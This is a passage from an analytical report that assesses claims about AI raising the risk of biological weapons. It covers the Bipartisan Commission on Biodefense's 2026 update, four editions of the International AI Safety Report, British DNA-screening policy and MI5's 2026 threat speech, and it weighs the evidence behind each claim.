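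The commission's spokespeople were less consistent about whether the danger had already arrived. The announcement in HSToday says that AI "may" accelerate the development of biological weapons and lists this as a top concern. Donna Shalala, a former health secretary who now chairs the commission with Ridge, said that AI "could" benefit attackers before defenders unless the country invests and sets clear policy. Ridge said that AI "is changing" the calculations of states and other adversaries.

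Most of the update is about defence. The commission wants the United States to invest in AI that can detect unusual outbreaks, help develop treatments, and determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. It also wants secure facilities for testing AI models before release, and screening that covers cloud labs and desktop synthesis machines as well as DNA sellers. The update does not estimate the cost of these proposals.

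AI companies know their models best, but they had a stake in these proposals because they would gain from a government programme to buy AI for biodefence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the June meeting, and the update recommends that federal agencies get access to advanced commercial models. Three of the update's seven endnotes cite OpenAI publications or an open letter whose first named signatory is OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

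### Three claims about the technology

The statement about "meaningful technical guidance" is the best supported. By mid-2026, leading models had outscored experts on practical virology questions, and beginners had written far better laboratory protocols with models' help. The word "guidance" fits this evidence because a beginner may still be unable to carry out good advice.

The commission also wrote that AI systems shorten the time needed to develop capabilities that once took years of specialised expertise and costly laboratories. There is less evidence for this claim. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, AI saved beginners some time but did not help more of them finish. Experts may save much more time, particularly on design, but the main uplift trials tested beginners.

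According to the update, biological design tools can predict how genetic changes will affect an organism. This is true of some narrow effects but misleading for the traits that matter most in a weapon, such as virulence, where the limits that the National Academies described in 2025 still seemed to hold.

### The claim about acquisition plans

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote in its update that controlled trials had shown people with "modest scientific backgrounds" producing significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. It added that the "gap closed across successive model generations in mere months". The update gives no citation for this evidence, which is the most important it presents.

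The likely source is the trials that Anthropic described in 2025, in which people drafted acquisition plans with or without Claude Opus 4. The commission describes participants similar to the people Anthropic said it was worried about, those with a basic scientific education. An Anthropic employee who works on safeguards against such weapons was on the programme for the June meeting, so the commission may have heard the result directly.

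If that is the source, it supports the first half of the sentence. The evidence comes from a company testing its own product, although biodefence experts graded the plans. The test covered only written plans, and the update does not mention the Massachusetts trial.

The second half of the sentence is confusing because the only gap mentioned so far is the one between people with AI and people without it. If that gap had closed, AI would no longer be helping, which is the opposite of what the commission meant. Published results suggest that the gap opened in the time between RAND's study of 2023 chatbots and Anthropic's study of a 2025 model, though the studies had different designs and the change took well over a year.

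The commission may have meant the gap between beginners and experts. Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with AI outperformed experts on some computer-based tasks, but they did not test acquisition plans, and one experiment cannot show how fast a gap closed over several generations of models. A developer could measure the change by repeating the same trial with each new model, and Anthropic may have unpublished results from such trials. Without a citation, readers can rely only on the first half of the sentence.

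In a note in the update, the commission called for "repeatable uplift trials measured against meaningful baselines" and cited the Virology Capabilities Test. That test compares models with virologists, so it is not an uplift trial.

### The paper on DNA screening

The commission cited an October 2025 paper in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, who found that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that DNA sellers' screening software did not reliably recognise them. They then worked with screening providers on a software patch that greatly improved detection. AI CERTs, a certification company, reports that about 3 per cent of the redesigned sequences still got through after the patch.

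The update describes a screening system that researchers had shown to be failing, but it omits that the same researchers had already helped to fix much of the problem. The omission matters for policy because the episode is evidence that developers can update screening as AI improves, and the commission recommends "adaptive" screening.

The commission also wrote that each redesigned protein "retained its function", but the researchers had estimated by computer which designs were likely to keep working, which is weaker evidence than a laboratory test. The broader warning still holds because a failure rate of 3 per cent remains, newer design tools may find new weaknesses, and a repair protects only the sellers that install it.

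### The claim about federal rules

The commission wrote in July 2026 that no federal framework required AI developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. This was correct, and there was still no such federal law in early December.

Other experts described the same gap. In August, *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard University report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), included a section on critical gaps in handling the biological risks of general-purpose models and an appendix of proposed laws. In October, Panjabi (2026) argued in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that the country needs more than voluntary safeguards. Panjabi was an ex officio member of the commission when it published the Blueprint, and so was partly restating a colleague's view.

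Some developers test their models even though they are not required to. OpenAI, for example, let SecureBio examine GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks before its release in November. But when testing is voluntary, a company can decline it altogether, or narrow or drop a test when a competitor is about to release a model.

Panjabi also called for clear triggers for action before a crisis, similar to the "if-then" strategy that the National Academies had recommended in 2025. The commission's update recommends having datasets, test facilities and trained experts ready in advance, but it does not specify which test result should trigger government action or what that action should be.

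## International and later British assessments, 2024 to 2026

More than two years passed between the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's 2024 Blueprint and its 2026 update on AI. The International AI Safety Report series produced four assessments in 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026, which makes it easier to see how expert judgment changed as evidence arrived. The first found no strong evidence that AI helped people obtain biological weapons, and by 2026 the series described models that give expert-level laboratory instructions. British officials have revised their view less openly, through policy papers and a yearly speech by the head of MI5. Neither the reports nor British officials have publicly given a date or probability for an AI-assisted attack.

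### Who writes the international report

The British government commissioned the report at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. About 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations have nominated experts to an advisory panel. The writers are independent and control the text, so a government that backs the report does not necessarily accept every finding.

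The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and includes no new experiments, so its conclusions about biology can only be as good as the studies available at the time of writing. It is also not entirely independent of the British government, whose AI Security Institute runs its secretariat. Agreement between the report and British officials therefore does not count as two independent opinions.

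The series began with the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, published in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025. A short update in October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, covered biological weapons again, and another in November covered technical safeguards and risk management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, covers all the risks of general-purpose AI in more than 200 pages, with 1,451 references.

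### Four versions of one judgment

The interim edition, published four months after RAND's comparison of attack plans, found no clear evidence that current systems made it easier for malicious people to obtain pathogens than the internet already did. It added that researchers had hardly assessed larger future threats. That January, the staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology had written less cautiously that language models did not significantly increase the risk.

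The January 2025 edition reported growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both beginners and experts. Language models had improved substantially on tests of weapons-related expertise and scientific reasoning, and AI had shown new abilities to design proteins and work with several types of scientific data at once. In some new tests, a model had written better plans for producing a weapon than experts with internet access, and one company had raised its own rating of biological risk from low to medium. The report still said that a real attempt would take substantial resources and expertise, and that AI's real-world effect was unclear.

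The October 2025 update connected AI more directly with weapons. It said preliminary tests indicated that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", but described the evidence as limited and contested. The January report had said that AI was already lowering some barriers. The two statements are compatible, because lowering a barrier is less than helping someone develop a weapon. The evidence from 2025 did not support reading the change from present to future tense as a decline in risk.

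The October paper acknowledged that weapons protocols may already be available online, but argued that AI can provide more detailed, tailored or accessible information. This is a better test of uplift than whether the information is new, the test that staff of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology relied on in 2024. The paper also pointed to a growing number of biological AI tools and to cloud laboratories, which were becoming more useful as general-purpose AI improved. It said some specialised knowledge and laboratory skill might spread more widely as a result, though people were still needed to carry out the work.

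The update also warned that laboratory evaluations may not capture the full complexity of developing a weapon. The best experiment on what beginners can do in a laboratory with AI, the Massachusetts trial, had ended less than two months before the update, but its results did not come out until 2026.

The February 2026 edition reported that general-purpose AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions, but that it remained difficult to assess how much material barriers still hinder attackers. It also described AI "co-scientists", systems that can support leading researchers and have independently arrived at findings that scientists had not yet published. Such systems matter more for skilled people than for beginners. On design tools, the edition cited a survey of 375 biological AI tools, only 3 per cent of which had any safeguards.

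| Edition | Judgment on biological weapons | Stated uncertainty | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | No strong evidence that current AI adds to what the internet offers | Future large-scale threats are hard to rule out | A few early uplift studies |
| First full edition, January 2025 | AI is lowering some barriers for beginners and experts | The real-world effect is unclear | Higher test scores, AI-written plans, protein design |
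| Update, October 2025 | AI could soon help users develop such weapons | The evidence is limited and contested | Preliminary tests, more design tools, better cloud laboratories |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions | The remaining effect of material barriers is hard to assess | Test results, developers' precautions, AI "co-scientists" |

The 2026 statement about instructions is the easiest of the four judgments to check, and the AI Security Institute's tests support it. The statement about material barriers is less confident than the 2023 British forecast, in which officials were almost certain that physical supply chains would remain an impediment. The two are compatible, because an obstacle can remain while nobody knows its size. But a government would need to know the size to decide how much to spend on controlling materials.

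None of the four judgments uses a standard probability word, and the only reference to time is "soon". The report's uncertainty is mostly about the quality of the evidence, which corresponds to what intelligence analysts call confidence. The report does not indicate how likely researchers think an attack is.

### What secrecy leaves out

In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that a full assessment was difficult because governments classify much of the relevant research. It said that confidentiality covers key evidence about malicious actors, the technical problems that hold them back, and safety assessments of AI models. Direct testing is often prohibited because the weapons are so dangerous.

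These gaps affect some parts of the question more than others. Researchers can publish a model's score on a biology test, but can rarely publish what a terrorist group tried and why it failed. A public review will therefore contain much about the knowledge AI can supply and little about intent, production or delivery. Its conclusions will also tend to change when someone publishes a new test, even if the more important news that year is classified.

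The secret evidence could be more alarming than the public evidence, or it could show that would-be attackers keep failing for reasons that a chatbot would not fix, in which case the public report would overstate the danger. The governments that back the report hold some of this evidence and could release short summaries of past failures without naming groups or methods. For example, they could state how often attempts failed because the attackers lacked skill rather than information.

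### Developers' precautions as evidence

The 2026 edition cites as evidence the extra biological safeguards that companies added to their models in 2025. These decisions carry some weight because safeguards that block biological questions also frustrate paying customers with legitimate work, which gives companies a reason not to add them without cause.

The difficulty is that these decisions rest largely on the same kind of test results that the report already cites. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives a 20 per cent chance that current models substantially help beginners. Suppose also that a very high test score is three times as likely if they do as if they do not. The score should raise the reader's estimate to about 43 per cent:

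(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43

If the company's decision were separate evidence of the same strength, it would raise the estimate again, to about 69 per cent. If the company acted only because of the score, its decision would add no new evidence and the estimate should stay at 43 per cent.

The right answer is probably in between, because companies also see unpublished trials and records of how people use their models. Each company's decision would be more useful as evidence if the company stated which results led to it. Readers could then tell whether a precaution reflected new information or only caution about a published score.

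### British policy on biological threats

In June 2023, four months before its forecast of AI risks to 2025, the British government published the UK Biological Security Strategy. It covers natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks, and aims to make the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. That date is a target for the government's work, not a forecast of when an attack would happen. A later implementation report covers progress in the two years to June 2025. The two documents are at best indirect evidence of what officials feared, because a government may invest in disease surveillance mainly to prepare for a natural pandemic.

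Screening DNA orders is the measure most clearly connected to AI. In October 2024 the UK government published *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which recommends voluntary checks on customers and the sequences they order. Britain already had binding rules on work with genetically modified microorganisms. These cover complete virus genomes that could be infectious, but they do not generally treat synthetic DNA as a microorganism. They also regulate laboratory work, whereas screening takes place before the material arrives.

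The UK government later wrote, in a paper deposited in Parliament, that wider access to synthetic DNA and RNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk", whether through accident or deliberate misuse. The sentence refers to new technologies for producing the material, not to AI, but it is one of the few official British statements to give any indication of the size of the risk.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of screening in December 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), Lord Vallance, a minister, told the House of Lords in February 2026 that the think tank had been invited to present the analysis to officials and an advisory panel. The invitation shows that the government was considering evidence on screening before that summer's news reports about new laws, though it did not commit the government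 to act.

### The August 2026 plans for synthetic DNA

In August 2026, ministers were considering binding rules, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Star. One option was to amend existing laws to require companies to verify that their customers were legitimate and to report warning signs to the authorities. Another was new legislation on biological weapons. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large collections of genome data.

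The option on data is the most closely connected with AI, because controlling genome data would affect what developers can train biological models to do. Screening works the same way whether a customer found a sequence in a textbook or had a model design it. The US National Academies made a similar point about data in 2025, when they identified it as the leading indicator of dangerous new design abilities.

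The plans are moderate evidence that ministers took the projected threat seriously. A law would impose costs on a British industry the government wants to grow, so ministers would be unlikely to consider one if they thought the danger was imaginary. But considering a law requires little commitment, and the details came from unnamed people. In the statements quoted by The Star, the government spokesperson mentioned emerging technologies and gene synthesis but not AI. The spokesperson said that Britain had been the second country to publish screening guidance and was "not standing still".

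As of 20 October 2026, the guidance was still voluntary and the government described mandatory screening as an option, according to EconoTimes. Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister that summer, had disbanded the technology department, whose officials had been dealing with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. He had also promoted the AI minister to the cabinet. The reorganisation may delay legislation, but it does not show that ministers have lost interest.

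A British law would have limited effect unless other countries with large DNA synthesis industries adopted similar rules. A United Nations working group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention was due to meet in Geneva from 7 to 11 December.

### MI5's warning of October 2026

Sir Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave the service's annual threat update on 13 October 2026. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his greatest worry about the misuse of AI was its potential to change the stakes on existing or even new biological weapons, though this had not yet happened.

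Other news outlets worded the claim differently. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) described the concern as terrorists developing biological weapons or creating new pathogens. CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) stated that AI could help make destructive biological weapons but did not specify who would make them. This difference matters because AI helps trained scientists and beginners in different ways.

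None of these accounts reports a date, a probability or a biological plot, so nobody can score the warning about the AI misuse that McCallum feared most. McCallum was more definite about terrorism in general in the same speech. CNN quoted the judgment that an attack is "highly likely", which means 80 to 90 per cent on the British probability yardstick.

McCallum was also concerned that less sophisticated attackers "may have a capability uplift" unless governments put effective guardrails in place, CNN reported. The government's forecast three years earlier said AI would almost certainly enable less sophisticated attackers to do things they previously could not. McCallum's statement is weaker because he said "may" and made the uplift conditional on what governments do. This does not necessarily mean MI5 had become less worried, since a spoken remark is less formal than a written assessment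 and neither statement is specifically about biology.

The firmest new evidence in the speech concerned non-biological attacks. McCallum said that MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. In 2023 the government had written only that AI had "the potential" to improve terrorists' attack planning. McCallum's statement does not show that AI helped the terrorists or that any of them had considered a biological weapon.

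Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, thought states and well-resourced groups were the more immediate concern. According to Constantin, Lentzos told The Guardian that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and that know-how, materials, equipment and delivery remain major barriers. The possible misuse cases that Anthropic had published a month before the speech fit this view better than a fear of untrained terrorists, because everyone involved was a working scientist. MI5 may have unreleased evidence about terrorists, but the public record supports Lentzos more.

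A year earlier, in the October 2025 update, McCallum had said that MI5 needed to examine "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems", as LBC (2025) reported. In the 2026 speech, he still treated AI as a risk in itself, but he also named biological weapons as the worst form of misuse. This shows a change in what MI5 chose to emphasise in public, but not when the service began to worry, because an intelligence agency may study a threat for years before its head mentions it.

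### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum used the speech to announce an AI Threat Assessment Centre within MI5. According to Constantin, its staff include specialists in cyber security and organised crime from other agencies, as well as people from the AI Security Institute. McCallum said it will give the government "a single version of the truth", so that departments do not offer competing views. The centre may be the most important development for future British projections, because analysts who know what attackers have tried will work with people who test the models. The international report lacks evidence of what attackers have tried, and AI companies see only what happens on their own systems.

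Ministers who receive only a single official view may also not learn that it depends on a disputed assumption, because experts disagree about how much of an obstacle laboratory skill is. The international report handled this better by stating that the evidence was contested. The centre could do the same by giving a probability and the main reason some of its analysts would choose a different one.

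The public may see little of this work. MI5's centre for terrorism sets a public national threat level but keeps its detailed assessments secret. If the AI centre does the same, its judgments on biological weapons may improve but be no easier for outsiders to check.

### How to judge a report that keeps changing

The international experts have changed their judgment mainly in response to test results and developers' safeguard decisions. Higher test scores are a reason to raise an estimate of what an attacker could learn. MI5 can also use intelligence about what people have tried to do, such as a foiled plot, which would be a reason to raise an estimate of how many people want to attempt an attack.

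The international report's judgments can't be given Brier scores, because none has a probability or a deadline. Concern rose steadily from one edition to the next, but that doesn't show that the earlier editions were wrong. Most of the judgments are about what AI can do at the time of writing, so concern should rise as the models improve, even if every edition is accurate. If experts had instead repeatedly raised their estimate of the chance of an attack by a fixed date, readers could fairly ask why they had not started higher.

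A better test is how soon a report covers an important change. Anthropic introduced its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025. The October update came out about five months later, and the next full edition almost nine months later, in February 2026. That difference matters because the AI Security Institute estimated that downloadable models were only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so by the time a yearly report describes a new ability, people may already be able to download a model that has it.

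Speed should not be the only standard, however. Experts who raised the alarm after every new test score would catch real changes quickly but also report many false ones. A good report also has to include reassuring evidence. The main result of the Massachusetts trial was reassuring, but the later reanalysis made it less so, and an edition that reported only one of the two would mislead its readers.

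Future editions could also include a few forecasts of what researchers will find before the next edition, so that readers can score them. An invented example is: "There is a 30 per cent chance that by February 2028 a published trial will show that AI at least doubles the share of beginners who complete advanced laboratory work." Experts nominated by 30 governments might not agree on one number, but they could publish the range of their answers.

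Forecasts of this kind have already been informative. The experts and forecasters surveyed about the Massachusetts trial overestimated how many people in each group would finish, and by much more in the AI group. So they expected too much both of beginners in general and of the help AI would give them.
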